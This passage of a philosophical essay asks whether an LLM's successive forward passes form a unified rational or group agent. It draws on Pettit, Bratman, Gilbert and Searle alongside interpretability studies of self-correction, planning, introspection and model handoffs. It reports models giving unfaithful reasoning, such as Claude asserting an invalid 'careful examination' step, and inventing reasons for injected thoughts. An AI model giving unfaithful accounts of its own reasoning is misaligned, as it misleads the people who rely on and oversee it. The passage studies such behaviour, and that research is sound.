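Yee, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Dissociation of Faithful and Unfaithful Reasoning in LLMs*, found that models recover from errors in their chains both openly and silently. Models recovered more often when errors were obvious or when there was more evidence for the right answer, but these factors affected open and silent recovery differently. Yee and colleagues infer that the two kinds of recovery have separate mechanisms.

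A silent correction doesn't by itself rule out Pettit's weaker unity, because people often change their minds without announcing it. But if the model drew the answer from memory, the correction was not a response to the chain's earlier text, just as a board can make a sensible decision without reading its minutes.

Bad steps that go uncorrected are more troubling. Arcuschin and colleagues gave six models problems from the Putnam competition, a hard undergraduate mathematics contest. One problem asks for which positive whole numbers n the equation 2aⁿ + 3bⁿ = 4cⁿ has a solution in positive whole numbers a, b and c. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, with reasoning off, correctly answered that only n = 1 works. But after trying one set of numbers for n = 2, which failed, it claimed that "after careful examination" there were no solutions for any n from 2 upwards. In a separate conversation, the same model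 judged this deduction obviously invalid.

The cases from Arcuschin and colleagues show that a chain can leave uncorrected a step that the same weights would reject elsewhere. They don't show that models never flag their illogical steps, because the study counted only steps that went unflagged in the chain. Reasoning models left such steps uncorrected less often than their non-reasoning counterparts.

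Some contradictions occur only between separate chains, so they can't count against any single chain. Asked whether the Ajay River in India is south of Salar de Arizaro in Argentina, Gemini 2.5 Flash answered no in 198 of 200 attempts, usually reasoning that India is in the northern hemisphere. Asked whether Salar de Arizaro is south of the Ajay River, it still answered no in 126 of 200 attempts, sometimes arguing that the comparison makes little sense for places on different continents. Across 15 models, the share of question pairs with this kind of systematic bias ranged from 0.04% to 13.5%.

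Each conversation is consistent on its own, like each person in Pettit's opinion poll. The inconsistency between conversations is evidence against treating the model as one rational agent across all of them. Testing a chain would require asking both questions in the same conversation.

### Norm, habit or fresh reading

A chain's self-correction has three possible explanations. The chain may hold itself to a norm, treating its earlier claims as its own and conflicts between them as something to settle. It may have a trained habit, so that words like "wait" and the sort of text that follows them have become likely at certain points. Or each pass may read the text afresh and correct it as it would correct anyone's.

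A chain might correct itself because each pass reads the text afresh, because it has a habit of repairing conflicts, or because it treats consistency as a norm. A fresh reading by every pass would be evidence of good judgement in the weights and not of unity in the chain, just as a proofreader can make a newspaper consistent without giving it beliefs. A habit that reliably repaired conflicts could be enough for Pettit's weaker unity, but Rovane would want more, because she distinguishes a commitment to rational unity from a mere tendency. Only the norm would make the chain answerable in the way Pettit thinks persons are.

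| What one could observe | If it is a norm | If it is a habit | If it is a fresh reading |
|---|---|---|---|
| The same error in the chain's text and in a stranger's | The chain repairs its own at least as reliably | The result depends on what the training examples contained | The chain corrects both equally often |
| "Wait" where nothing is wrong | It leads to a real check | It is common and often idle | It is rare |
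| What follows a withdrawn claim | Conclusions that depended on it change too | They may stay as they were | They change where a pass notices the conflict |
| An arbitrary but harmless earlier choice | The chain keeps to it, or says why it is switching | There is no particular pattern | It counts for no more than a stranger's choice |

For models without reasoning training, the blind spot makes both the norm and the fresh reading unlikely. Tsui also found an internal cause. The difference between a model's activations after an error in its own text and after the same error in a user's message forms a consistent direction. When Tsui subtracted that direction while two small models, from the Llama and Qwen families, processed their own errors, the models corrected more of those errors. Subtracting a random direction had little effect at moderate strengths. When the subtraction was very strong,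 the Llama model sometimes wrote the marker that opens its own turn before correcting, as though its earlier words were someone else's message. So these models find errors more easily in text that they process as another speaker's.

"Wait" seems to work through a different mechanism, since it hardly moves the activations along this direction. Tsui suggests that models learn from ordinary text, before any fine-tuning, that people reconsider after such words.

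The small blind spot in reasoning models fits all three explanations, so telling them apart requires other evidence. In *Reasoning-Finetuning Repurposes Latent Representations in Base Models*, Ward, Lin and colleagues (2025) looked for what triggers backtracking in a small reasoning model fine-tuned from Llama 8B. They found that adding a certain direction to the model's activations made it write "wait" and "hmm" much more often. The effect was strongest when they computed the direction from positions about 8 to 13 tokens before the backtracking began, usually around the start of the previous sentence.

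The same direction already exists in the original Llama model, but adding it there doesn't produce backtracking. Training seems to have connected an existing representation to a new behaviour. The direction doesn't directly raise the probability of the word "wait", so it probably represents something more abstract, perhaps uncertainty or a sense that the argument has gone wrong.

The signal that Ward and colleagues found should not be called an error detector, because it was active in many places where no backtracking followed and absent in some places where backtracking did follow. They counted words like "wait", which doesn't show whether the model then fixed anything. Random noise also made the model write "wait" more often. They studied one model and think they have found only one part of the mechanism. For now, the evidence best fits the view that self-correction is a trained habit,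 at least for small models. The habit sometimes catches real errors but also runs when there are none.

*What Precedent Reveals About Group Agency* suggests a way to look for a norm by studying the US Supreme Court. It considers cases in which the justices face a discursive dilemma, so that only a minority of them support a premise stated in the Court's opinion. It compares the influence of such premises on later cases with that of reasoning a majority supported. Equal influence would suggest that the Court has a mind of its own, bound by what it said. If the majority-supported reasoning had more influence, the Court's mind would reduce to the minds of its members.

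One could test a chain in a similar way. In the problem of the two buckets, either up or down can count as positive, as long as the choice stays the same. An experimenter could let a model choose, then give it a further step in which the other choice would be slightly more convenient. In a second version, the user's message would include the same choice as part of another student's working. If the chain kept to its own choice more firmly than to the student's, and announced any switch, its own record would be binding it in a way that the student's doesn't. If it kept to both equally firmly, a fresh reading of the text would explain the results just as well.

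The model itself would have to make the choice, because Macar and colleagues found that planted sentences have weaker effects than ones the model writes. The experiment would also need a second challenge, because training could make a model favour its own text without making it answerable for that text. The experimenter could point out a conflict of a kind that is rare in training data and see whether the chain revises the right claim or defends it with a relevant reason. Wang asks that any such experiment specify in advance which result would count for one explanation and against a rival, and these predictions at least do that.

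### Whether training explains the corrections away

A sceptic could object that developers trained the models to write corrections, so a correction is evidence of that training and not of an agent.

One objection to group minds that Pettit considers is that behaviour doesn't count as an agent's if it comes from remote control or "advance rigging". A recording that plays "wait, that's wrong" at a fixed moment would be rigged in this sense, because it would play regardless of what came before. In the pens example, a correction that isn't rigged would disappear if the text had contained 168, and would become "not 178" if the text had contained 178. Training that produces this sensitivity has given the model a general ability, and each correction still depends on what the chain has written.

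Tsui's training experiment suggests that the ability to self-correct generalises. He fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B on 5,306 examples from reasoning models, most of them containing corrections. The blind spot shrank by 76% on mathematical test problems, even though fewer than 2% of the training examples were mathematical. The model can't have learned this by memorising corrections to those problems.

The other objection is that a state has no definite meaning without the right kind of history, such as natural selection or individual training. Pettit replies that a group's judgements get their meaning from the words its members use. Even someone who accepts the objection should treat a language model's training as a candidate for that history.

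We also don't normally dismiss a habit because of where it came from. A child checks her sums because a teacher took marks off for mistakes, and a company has an audit committee because the law requires one. Both are really checking, provided they would catch an error. Tsui attributes the blind spot to training on polished answers, which contain few examples of self-correction. If training explains both why some chains correct themselves and why others don't, then the fact that the habit came from training can't settle whether a chain that has it is rationally unified.

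The sceptic is right, though, that training can teach a model to write the words of a check without doing one. The word "wait" is therefore not evidence of a check, and only repairs of known errors should count. Tsui's fine-tuned Llama still did badly by that measure. It reached the right answer only 23% of the time after a realistic error in its own text, and only about 30% of the time after the same error in a user's message. Those figures are a better reason to doubt that its chains have rational unity than the fact that it was trained to correct itself.

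## Testing for shared intention and joint commitment

People can act together without forming a group agent, as the rescuers on the beach did. So even if a chain lacks rational unity, its passes might still work together on a proof the way two friends walk to the station together. The philosophers Michael Bratman, Margaret Gilbert and John Searle give competing accounts of what makes an activity shared. All three wrote about people, so applying their accounts to forward passes extends them.

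All of these accounts assume that the participants can form intentions. It is doubtful that a single pass can, and a chain might fail the test for that reason alone. But if we suppose for now that a pass can have something like an intention, we can ask whether the passes in a chain are related to one another as people who act together are.

### Two people on a walk

Suppose Ruth and Sam are walking to the station together. Two strangers catching the same train could walk side by side at the same speed, and an onlooker might not be able to tell the two pairs apart. Bratman, in his 1993 paper *Shared Intention* and related work, explains the difference by individual intentions that interlock:

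- **Intending the joint activity.** Ruth intends that they walk to the station, and so does Sam. Neither intends only to do their own share of the walking.
- **Acting through the other's intention.** Each intends that the walk happen partly because the other intends it too. If Ruth marched Sam to the station at gunpoint, she would intend that they go, but not that they go because he wants to.
- **Meshing plans.** Each intends that they get there by plans that fit together. Ruth may be walking for exercise and Sam for company, but they have a problem if she will only go by the river and he will only go by the road.
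- **Common knowledge.** Each knows all this, knows that the other knows it, and so on.
- **Mutual responsiveness.** If Sam stops to tie his shoe, Ruth waits. If Ruth turns into a side street, Sam follows her or objects.

In his 2014 book *Shared Agency*, Bratman claims only that conditions of this kind are sufficient for shared intention, so a pair that fails one of them might still share an intention in some other way.

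Gilbert's 1990 paper *Walking Together* argues that such intentions are not enough for two people to be walking together. If Sam strides ahead without a word, Ruth is entitled to rebuke him, even if he has changed his mind. Gilbert explains this by a joint commitment. Ruth and Sam commit themselves as one body to walking together when they openly show each other that they are ready to do so. Neither can cancel the commitment alone, so Sam needs Ruth to release him before he goes off by himself. Someone who has only made a personal decision to take a walk on Sunday can drop the idea without asking anyone.

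Bratman accepts that people who act together usually acquire obligations to each other, but denies that shared intention requires them. Two people could share an intention to sing a duet on the understanding that either may stop at any time.

Searle denies that shared intentions can be built out of individual ones. In a 1990 paper, he compares people in a park who all run to the same shelter when it starts to rain with dancers who make the same movements as part of a ballet. Each person caught in the rain thinks "I am running to the shelter". Each dancer has a we-intention, "we are performing this dance", and intends their own steps as part of it. Searle places the we-intention entirely inside the individual, so Sam could still intend that they walk to the station even if he were hallucinating Ruth.

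### What successive passes lack

Take passes 400 and 401 in a chain that writes a proof. The table applies each condition to them and adds Gilbert's.

| Condition | Ruth and Sam | Passes 400 and 401 |
|---|---|---|
| Intending the joint activity | Each intends that they walk to the station | Either might represent the finished proof, but need not represent another pass as a partner |
| Acting through the other's intention | Each relies on the other's wanting to go | Pass 401 can use a plan that pass 400 stored, but not the reverse |
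| Meshing plans | They agree on the river or the road | The plans usually fit, because the same weights produce both |
| Common knowledge | Each knows what the other intends | Pass 401 can read what pass 400 stored, while pass 400 can at most predict pass 401 |
| Mutual responsiveness | Each adjusts to the other | Only pass 401 can adjust |
| Release and rebuke | Sam needs Ruth's release, and she can rebuke him | Pass 400 has finished before anything could release or rebuke it |

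Most of the failures come from the order in which the passes run. Pass 400 ends before pass 401 begins, and its stored results don't change afterwards. A more capable model would have the same problem. Two people exchanging letters also take turns, and replies may be slow, but each can answer the other's last letter. In a chain, pass 402 can respond to pass 401, but pass 400 never gets another turn.

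Units larger than a single forward pass are better candidates for mutual responsiveness. A user and a virtual instance respond to each other over many turns, and each thread in Group Think can change direction in response to the others. If we are looking for mutual responsiveness, we should look among the threads rather than among the passes of one thread.

The plans of successive passes mesh, but not in Bratman's sense, which requires each person to intend that the plans fit together and to be ready to adjust if they don't. Plans can agree without any such intention, as two printed copies of a timetable do.

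Gilbert's account fits even less well. A joint commitment starts with the parties showing one another that they are ready, but pass 401 doesn't exist when pass 400 runs, so the two can't do this. A later pass can contribute to the sentence "that approach was a mistake", but the passes that chose the approach can't apologise, explain themselves or do better. When a model writes "let me try another method", it abandons the old one without needing anyone's permission, which on Gilbert's view is how personal decisions work.

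If there is a joint commitment in a chat, the parties are more likely to be the user and the virtual instance. Someone who has agreed with a chatbot to practise French can complain when it switches to English, or agree to the switch. Keshet would deny that the chatbot has committed itself to anything, but the exchange at least has the structure of a joint commitment, because both parties are still there to respond.

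Searle's account is the only one not threatened by the passes running in sequence, because a single individual can have a we-intention. Pass 400 could in principle have one by itself. It would have to represent its own token as a contribution to something that "we" are doing and, Searle adds, have some sense of others as possible partners. These requirements are demanding for a single forward pass, whose output may be just a bracket.

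### Preparing for later passes

A defender of the group could reply that an earlier pass might allow for later ones in advance. If Ruth knows that Sam has a bad knee, she can set off slowly before he does anything she could respond to. A pass would do something similar if it computed results it didn't need for its own output and stored them for later passes.

*Do Language Models Plan Ahead for Future Tokens?* (Wu, Morris and Levine, 2024) calls this pre-caching and contrasts it with breadcrumbs, where a pass computes only what helps with its own next token, and the results happen to help later passes as well. An employee who is leaving may write a guide for her successor or just leave her working notes in a shared folder, and the successor could manage with either. So the fact that later passes rely on stored results doesn't show that earlier passes computed those results for later use.

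Training can encourage preparation because it adjusts the weights to improve the predictions at all positions together. If storing something at position 10 improves the prediction at position 15, training reinforces storing it. Wu and colleagues removed this influence, so that training adjusted each position's computation only to improve its own prediction. They call the resulting models myopic. A myopic model can still read what earlier passes stored, but it was never trained to store anything just for later use. If it predicts text as well as an ordinary model does, then the information each pass computes for its own prediction is enough for later passes, as the breadcrumbs hypothesis holds.

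The first experiment used an artificial task designed to reward preparation. At each position the model received a random number, which it usually only had to repeat. With probability p, a signal told it instead to take the previous ten numbers, multiply each by ten, and add up the sines of the results. A small network struggles to compute ten sines at once, but it can easily compute one at each position and store it. With p at 1%, about 90% of the sines are never useful to any later position (0.99¹⁰ ≈ 0.90). The ordinary model learned to compute them anyway. Its error was 0.096, compared with 1.10 for the myopic model and 1.26 for a model that always answers zero.

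On ordinary text, preparation mattered much less. Wu and colleagues trained models with the design of the smallest GPT-2, which has 124 million parameters. The prediction error was 3.28 for the ordinary model, 3.40 for the myopic one, and 5.33 for a model that couldn't use anything from earlier positions. Access to earlier positions thus reduced the error by 2.05 points in the ordinary model and by 1.93 points, or 94% as much, in the myopic one. The ordinary model also gave up very little accuracy on the current token to prepare for later ones. When the researchers trained a network to use the ordinary model's stored results and concentrate on the current token alone, its error was only 0.02 points lower.

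But pre-caching mattered more in larger models. Wu and colleagues tested the Pythia family of open models, from 14 million to 2.8 billion parameters, and found that pre-caching was no longer negligible in the largest. Current commercial models are far bigger, so they may pre-cache more, although we can't infer how much from these results.

Researchers can often predict a model's later tokens from its internal state at the current position, but *Understanding the Emergence of Seemingly Useless Features in Next-Token Predictors* (2026) suggests that this is mostly not evidence of preparation. In Google's Gemma 2, for predictions up to five tokens ahead, pre-cached features contributed less than features the model needed for its current prediction. The paper concludes that look-ahead arises because different positions need similar features, as the breadcrumbs explanation holds.

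How far ahead a model's stored information extends also depends on the task. *Internal Planning in Language Models* (2025) reports that models producing strings from an artificial grammar stored information mainly about the next few tokens, while models trained to find paths through a network stored a comparatively large amount about later tokens. This makes sense because the first step of a path may be wrong if the model doesn't take the destination into account.

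None of this amounts to a shared intention. A later pass can use a stored sine, but the sine doesn't represent that pass or the sum it will contribute to. The preparation also comes from training, as a squirrel's habit of burying nuts comes from evolution, and a squirrel can bury nuts without cooperating with its future self.

The distinction between pre-caching and breadcrumbs doesn't settle whether a model plans, either. Suppose a model has already chosen the word that will end a line of verse. Representing that word helps with the current token, because the word affects how the line should begin. A myopic model could therefore learn to plan in this way, and its plan would count as a breadcrumb. Pre-caching can also happen without any plan, as it did with the sines. To find out whether a chain contains anything like an intention, we need to look for states that represent an outcome and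 guide the passes towards it.

### One agent's plans over time

Bratman developed a theory of individual intention in *Intention, Plans, and Practical Reason* (1987) before he wrote about shared intention. People can't think everything through at the moment of acting, so they make partial plans and fill in the details later. Suppose Ruth decides on Monday to visit her sister on Friday. She stops weighing whether to go, turns down a lunch invitation that would clash with the visit, and starts thinking about trains. She won't reopen the question unless something important changes. For Bratman, these roles in her planning distinguish Ruth's intention from a mere desire to see her sister.

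Monday's Ruth and Friday's Ruth fail mostly the same conditions for a shared intention as the passes do. Monday's Ruth can predict what Friday's Ruth will do but can't respond to it, while Friday's Ruth remembers the decision. If she decides on Friday to stay at home, she doesn't need her earlier self to release her. Yet we would say that one person dropped her plan, not that two people failed to cooperate.

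The one-way objection is therefore a good reason to deny that the passes share an intention, but a single intention could still extend across all of them. The order of the passes is not enough to support that claim, because a row of dominoes also falls in one direction. For a single intention to extend across the passes, the chain also needs states that work like Ruth's plan.

Beckmann and Butlin describe the best-known example, which comes from Anthropic's 2025 research on the internal workings of Claude. Asked for a line to rhyme with "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", the model wrote "His hunger was like a starving rabbit". An internal feature representing "rabbit" was already active at the line break, before the model wrote the second line. Attention streams then carried the feature forward, which made words leading towards "rabbit" more likely. Beckmann and Butlin argue that the feature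 functions essentially as an intention, since it forms before the action, directs it and causes the outcome it represents.

In Bratman's terms, the feature settles how the line will end and guides the choice of means, such as comparing the hunger to a starving animal's. It's less clear that the feature has the stability of an intention. Ruth keeps to her plan despite small temptations, but one successful couplet can't show whether the model would have kept to "rabbit" if a better rhyme had come up halfway through.

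The example also shows why the intention is hard to assign to one pass. The pass at the line break contained the plan but didn't write "rabbit", and the pass that wrote "rabbit" came after the line's direction was set. If there is an intention here, the chain or the virtual instance both formed it and carried it out.

That intention would also depend on the model staying the same. Beckmann and Butlin imagine a different model taking over after "His hunger". Without the "rabbit" feature, it might finish the line with "grew into a lifelong habit". Human co-authors, by contrast, can tell each other how the poem is supposed to end.

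A model can also settle on the subject of a whole answer before it starts writing. G. and Lindsey (2026), in *From Simulation to Enaction*, gave Llama 3.1 70B eight open requests, such as to think of a food and explain why it is interesting, and collected 50 answers to each. For every request, the version Meta trained as an assistant covered a much narrower range of topics than the base version, which was trained only to predict text.

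A narrow range could reflect strong preferences alone, but G. and Lindsey also planted the opening of an answer on another topic, such as "Haggis is". The assistant version was less certain about its later tokens when these words followed the open request than when they followed a request to describe haggis. The base version became more certain, as expected of a system that only predicts text, because the planted words narrow down what could come next. The assistant version seems to have had an answer under way that the planted words interrupted.

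### Whether a later pass treats a plan as its own

Ruth's Friday journey carries out her Monday plan partly because she takes the plan to be hers. In later work, Bratman describes intentions as linking a person's life over time, since the earlier intention and the later act refer to each other. If Ruth travelled because she found a train ticket that someone else had put in her coat, she might make the same journey, but she would not be carrying out her own plan. We can therefore ask whether later passes distinguish what earlier passes were about to do from what someone else put into the text.

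Lindsey (2026), in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, tested this on several Claude models. The model reads a sentence and has to name the word that comes to mind. The experimenter replaces its answer with an unrelated word, such as "bread", and then asks whether the model meant to say that or said it by accident. Models usually reply, correctly, that it was an accident. Anthropic first presented this work in October 2025, in *Signs of introspection in large language models*.

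A model could disown a planted word by rereading the sentence and working out afresh what it would have said, or by drawing on what earlier passes had stored about the word they were about to produce. To distinguish these, Lindsey added the pattern of activity that represents "bread" to the model's internal states while it was reading the sentence, before the planted word. Although the text was the same, Claude Opus 4.1 became less likely to disown the word. In one example, it invented a reason for having thought of bread, then admitted that the reason was strange.

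The effect depended on which word's pattern was added and when. As a control, Lindsey added the pattern for some other word, and when comparing models, he counted only the drop in disowning beyond what this control produced. Adding the pattern for "bread" after the planted word, during the follow-up question, didn't have a similar effect. Lindsey also checked how often the model could still copy the sentence correctly, in case the added pattern had made it misread the text.

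Lindsey tested 50 pairs of sentences and planted words, and shows the drop in disowning as curves, without giving a percentage. Opus 4 and 4.1 had the largest drops, and many other models had smaller ones. The paper's figure of about 20% comes from a separate experiment, in which Lindsey told the model that he might inject a "thought" and asked whether it noticed one. At the best settings, Opus 4.1 noticed and correctly named the injected concept in about 20% of trials. In 100 trials without an injection, it never claimed to notice one. Detection worked best with injections about two-thirds of the way through the network, whereas the planted-word effect peaked just over halfway. Lindsey infers that the two abilities use different mechanisms, so the 20% can't be used as a success rate for planted words.

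The planted-word experiment is the best evidence so far that later passes connect a word to the states that came before it, and don't only check whether the word suits the text. It also shows that the later passes can be misled, because after the injection the model claimed a word it had never chosen and made up an explanation. A judge who asks a model whether it meant something should therefore give much less weight to its stated reasons than to whether its answer changes when the earlier states change.

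G. and Lindsey found a similar dependence in Llama 3.1 70B by swapping parts of its cache. They told the model to answer a question and then report whether someone had planted the beginning of its answer. When it had freely chosen a food, it correctly reported that nobody had planted the beginning. They then replaced the cached keys and values at the user's words with those from the request to describe haggis. For each of the eight kinds of question, at least one timing of the swap made the model falsely report planting.

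The swap also worked in the other direction. When they planted "Haggis is" after the open request, or a similar opening on four other kinds of question, the model gave a probability between 0.56 and 0.99 that the text was planted. After the swap made the stored state match the planted text, the probability fell below 0.01 for four of the five kinds and to 0.16 for the fifth. The swap worked even after the answer was complete, so the model seems to make the comparison only when it needs to report on it.

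However, the swap replaced the model's record of the user's request along with any intention stored there. If that record now shows a request for haggis but the answer is about pizza, the model has good reason to suspect interference, whatever it intended. The results before any swap are better evidence of a stored intention, because the model flagged the planted topic and accepted its own even though the open request fits haggis and pizza equally well. It could still have done this without a stored intention, by working out afresh which food it would probably have picked.

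Detection is also unreliable in more recent models. *Prefill Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that Claude Opus 4.5 distinguished tampered text from its own with a balanced accuracy of 55% to 68%, depending on the kind of output, where guessing would give 50%. A person this poor at telling their own decisions from someone else's would have trouble keeping to a plan.

Researchers also disagree about what detection involves. *Can LLMs Introspect?* (2026), which surveys the evidence, cites Lederman and Mahowald's argument that models notice something abnormal without reliably identifying the injected concept, and often fall back on common words. The paper accepts that models detect injections but questions whether they represent their own states in doing so or merely register an irregularity and report it. The first criticism has less force against the planted-word experiment,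 which used an unrelated word's pattern as the control. The second applies directly, because a mechanism that compares a word with an earlier prediction could flag a mismatch without representing either as belonging to anyone.

A mechanism of that kind might be enough for this test. Bratman's account requires later acts to be sensitive to earlier plans, and most people follow through on their plans without thinking "this plan is mine". Keshet sets a higher standard, denying that language models have "a unified perspective from which outputs are generated as endorsed or disavowed". The experiments show models endorsing some outputs and disavowing others on the basis of internal states, so part of what he describes occurs. He could reply that endorsing or disavowing an output means nothing to the model, and no result about which states influence which reports would refute that.

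The later passes that Lindsey studied drew on something that never reached the text, which looks more like memory than like communication. This weakens a comparison that a defender of the group view could make, between later passes and a board that checks its minutes before confirming that a letter came from the company. But being able to access an intention doesn't prove that it is one's own. If surgeons could connect Sam's memory to Ruth's intentions, those intentions wouldn't become his just because he could recall them.

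It is also unclear what exactly is recognising itself here. G. and Lindsey had five models read answers from all five, and each made its most confident predictions when reading its own. The base version of Llama showed no such advantage. Part of the cause is a simple mechanism that lowers a model's uncertainty when the incoming tokens are unsurprising, and it would respond the same way to someone else's text that matched what the model would have written. The model was also more confident when it was playing the character that had written the text, and most confident when that character was the ordinary assistant. If a chatbot wrote half an answer as a pirate and then returned to its usual manner, we should expect the later passes to treat the pirate's half as slightly less their own.

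## Testing the relay-team comparison

The passes in a chain can't share an intention as two walkers do, because an earlier pass can't respond to a later one. A relay race has the same one-way order. Four runners each cover 100 metres, and the first can't affect the last leg once she has handed over the baton, but we still say that the team won.

Even if the relay-team comparison fits well, it would support only a modest conclusion. Four runners who met that morning share a purpose, but like the rescuers on the beach, they have no settled way of deciding anything beyond this race, so on Pettit's account they need not be a group agent. If the passes are like these runners, a finished proof could be the joint achievement of many agents without the chain having any beliefs.

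### Doctors with perfect notes

Birch makes a similar comparison with doctors. When he was growing up in the UK, patients saw the same doctor each time, but now they usually see a different one, who relies on notes. He imagines a doctor who promises a patient that they will still have the same doctor after he is replaced, because his successor will receive a full transcript of every appointment. No patient would accept this, and Birch thinks that a chatbot's transcript likewise doesn't turn separate processing events into one lasting companion.

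One reply is that the doctors differ in ways that copies of a model don't. They trained in different places, one may be more alert than the other, and each knows many things that aren't in the notes. Copies of a model have the same weights, and apart from those they have only the text to go on. For a fair comparison, each new doctor would need the same brain and the same history of experiences as the last one. It is much less obvious that a patient loses anyone when one such doctor replaces another.

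But this reply also weakens the case for a relay team. The more alike the doctors are, the more natural it is to say that the patient has one doctor, and a team needs at least two members. Likewise, if each runner were a perfect continuation of the last, we would say that one person ran 400 metres.

*On Birch's "AI Consciousness"* makes a different objection. Transcripts can't make two doctors the same person because something else, such as a brain or a rich mental life, already settles who each doctor is. A chatbot has nothing comparable that could override its conversation record. The essay still leans towards Birch's view that a record alone can't make a lasting individual, but it denies that the doctor example shows this.

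The stored keys and values, rather than the written record, may be what unites the passes in an answer, because they carry more information between passes than the words do. While the same model keeps running, it can rebuild the keys and values from the text, so it is hard to tell which of the two matters. They can be distinguished when a different model takes over, because it inherits the text but computes its own keys and values.

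### Handing over a half-written chain

If the baton is only the text, another model of equal ability should carry on without loss. If it also includes the stored states, switching models should cause some loss, as Beckmann and Butlin expect. But a loss could also occur because the new model is worse at the task, so an experiment needs to report how well each model does alone.

Lu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning Relay*, did this with 5,000 problems from the MATH benchmark. A stronger model wrote a complete solution to each problem. They cut the solution where 25%, 50% or 75% of its total log-probability had accumulated, a measure of the model's uncertainty rather than of how much it had written. A model that scored lower on its own then received the question and the partial solution and completed it. The table gives the percentage of correct answers.

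| Starts | Finishes | Finisher alone | Cut at 25% | Cut at 50% | Cut at 75% | Starter alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 4B | Gemma 3 1B | 36.3 | 41.8 | 49.9 | 55.3 | 68.1 |
| Gemma 3 4B | Llama 3.1 8B | 47.8 | 43.6 | 53.2 | 63.8 | 68.1 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | Gemma 3 1B | 36.3 | 36.2 | 38.5 | 42.0 | 60.8 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | Llama 3.1 8B | 47.8 | 42.2 | 46.3 | 50.1 | 60.8 |

Every mixed chain did worse than the starter alone, although according to the paper's abstract such chains often preserve accuracy and sometimes improve it. In four of the 12 cases, the chain also did worse than the finisher alone. Llama 8B, for example, scored 47.8% alone and 46.3% when it took over halfway through a solution by the larger Llama model.

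Lu and colleagues think that models continue chains from their own family better because their internal representations are more compatible. That explanation would fit the view that the baton includes more than text, but the figures don't clearly support it. When given three quarters of a Llama 70B solution, Gemma 1B gained 5.7 points over its solo score, while Llama 8B gained only 2.3. Gemma 1B, the weaker model, had more room to improve, so this doesn't refute the explanation either. No pairing has a model finish its own interrupted solution, so some of the loss may come from the interruption itself.

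In *Reasoning that Travels*, Cheng, Chen and colleagues (2026) used small reasoning models and cut each chain into ten parts. The receiving model got the first part, then the first two, and so on. In one version it had to answer immediately, and in the other it could continue reasoning. With complete chains, the receivers came close to the accuracy of the models that wrote them. Averaged over all pairings and both versions, the gap was 0.17 percentage points on AIME mathematics problems, 0.46 on a multiple-choice knowledge test and 3.63 on logic puzzles. One of the receivers, Qwen3-0.6B, solves only 15.6% of those AIME problems on its own.

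Much of this success is copying. When receivers had to answer AIME problems immediately, 94.5% of their first correct answers came at or after the point where the chain stated the answer. When they could continue reasoning, 88.1% came before that point. The second figure may overstate how much the chain helped, because it can include problems that a receiver could solve alone.

Cheng and colleagues therefore also looked at 494 cases in which the receiver failed alone but succeeded with a partial chain that didn't yet contain the answer. In 235 of them, the text supplied an approach, such as a useful equation or a way to split the problem into cases. In 234, it supplied concrete intermediate results, and the rest were mixed or unclear. A language model sorted the cases, and the researchers agreed with it on 42 of the 50 they checked. Each receiver had several chances at each problem, one for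 each length of chain, so some of the successes may have been lucky. Still, written text evidently carries plans as well as results from one model to another.

### Good starts, bad starts and false reasoning

When a relay team puts its fastest runner first, the later runners benefit from her lead. Li and Goyal (2025), in *Off-Trajectory Reasoning*, tested whether models benefit similarly when a stronger model starts their reasoning. For each model, they chose questions that it solved at most once in eight attempts. They then began its reasoning with 20% to 80% of a stronger model's chain and let it continue.

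Ten models had enough difficult mathematics questions for the test. On questions that were hard for all of them, none got more than 9.2% right with this help. On the questions that each model found hard individually, the models averaged 26.7%, but 18.6% of the supplied starts already contained the correct answer. The models sometimes rejected that answer and gave a wrong one. They did better in programming, where the best models got almost half of the shared hard questions right.

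These results are compatible with those of Cheng and colleagues, because Li and Goyal kept only questions that the receiver almost never solved. A good start seems to help a model much more with problems it can nearly solve than with problems far beyond it. In a relay, by contrast, even a slow runner can finish if a teammate brings the baton close enough to the line. A model that takes over a proof has to use what the earlier passes wrote, and it can fail to.

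Li and Goyal also tested whether models could recover from a bad start. They took part of a model's correct solution to one question and added the opening fifth of its reasoning about a different question. On mathematics questions that all 15 models normally solved every time, the models still answered correctly 74.9% of the time. Across the programming tests, they recovered 59.1% of the time. AM-Thinking-32B, which had the best mathematics scores, recovered only 33.4% of the time, while the much smaller Qwen3-1.7B recovered 98.4% of the time.

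The same model wrote both pieces of text and processed them with its own weights, so the failures in this test can't come from one model's inability to use another's stored states. Misleading text is enough to make a chain fail. A drop in accuracy after a handover is therefore not good evidence that the second model couldn't use the first model's stored states.

Interruptions did the most damage at the beginning, before the model had restated the question. When Li and Goyal kept the first paragraph of the original reasoning, all but two models recovered more than 83.5% of the time. The restatement adds no information, but it seems to help later passes return to the right problem.

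Training also affects how well a model handles such text. Small models that Li and Goyal trained on AM-Thinking's solutions inherited its poor recovery, even though the training data contained only correct solutions. Reinforcement learning then improved recovery by 15 to 29 percentage points. Relay runners also practise their handovers, so a failed handover between two models may be better evidence about each model's training than about what connects the passes.

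Aggarwal, Mishra and Awekar (2026), in *Evaluating Inter-Model Reasoning Transfer*, measured how readily a model accepts faulty reasoning from another. Four models wrote solutions, and seven others received them as plain text. The receivers reached the writer's conclusion 96.6% of the time on arithmetic problems and 80.5% on commonsense questions. The writers then rewrote their solutions with one fatal error and no final answer. On arithmetic problems that a receiver had solved alone, the altered reasoning led it to a wrong answer 49.2% of the time.

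This probably overstates how easily the models are misled, because the prompt told them to answer "using the logic provided". About a quarter of the altered solutions in a checked sample were also incoherent, so some may have confused the receivers rather than persuaded them. Errors written by Phi4-Reasoning misled receivers on 77% of the arithmetic problems, compared with 15% for errors written by a 14-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1.

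None of these experiments isolates the effect of the stored states. A better one would use two different models with the same solo accuracy. In one run, the first model would reread its own half-written text and continue it, and in another, the second model would continue the same text. Mathematics may also be the wrong subject, because models tend to write out their plans. Switching models would most likely lose a plan that the text doesn't reveal, such as the rhyme that Claude had chosen before it wrote the line. An experimenter could check how often the second model ends the line with the same word as the first.

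### A relay in daily use

In speculative decoding, a large model checks tokens that a small one has drafted, so two models already work on one text. *Acceptance-Aware Draft Model Training for Speculative Decoding* (2026) calls the method "widely adopted". *Self-Speculation for Faster Reasoning Models* (2026) gives the rule for keeping a drafted token. If the large model gives it probability p and the small model gave it probability d, the software keeps it with probability

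min(1, p ÷ d)

The software replaces the first rejected token with one that had a higher probability under the large model than under the small one, sampling in proportion to the difference. If the whole draft is accepted, the large model supplies one more token, according to *Faster LLM Inference via Sequential Monte Carlo* (2026).

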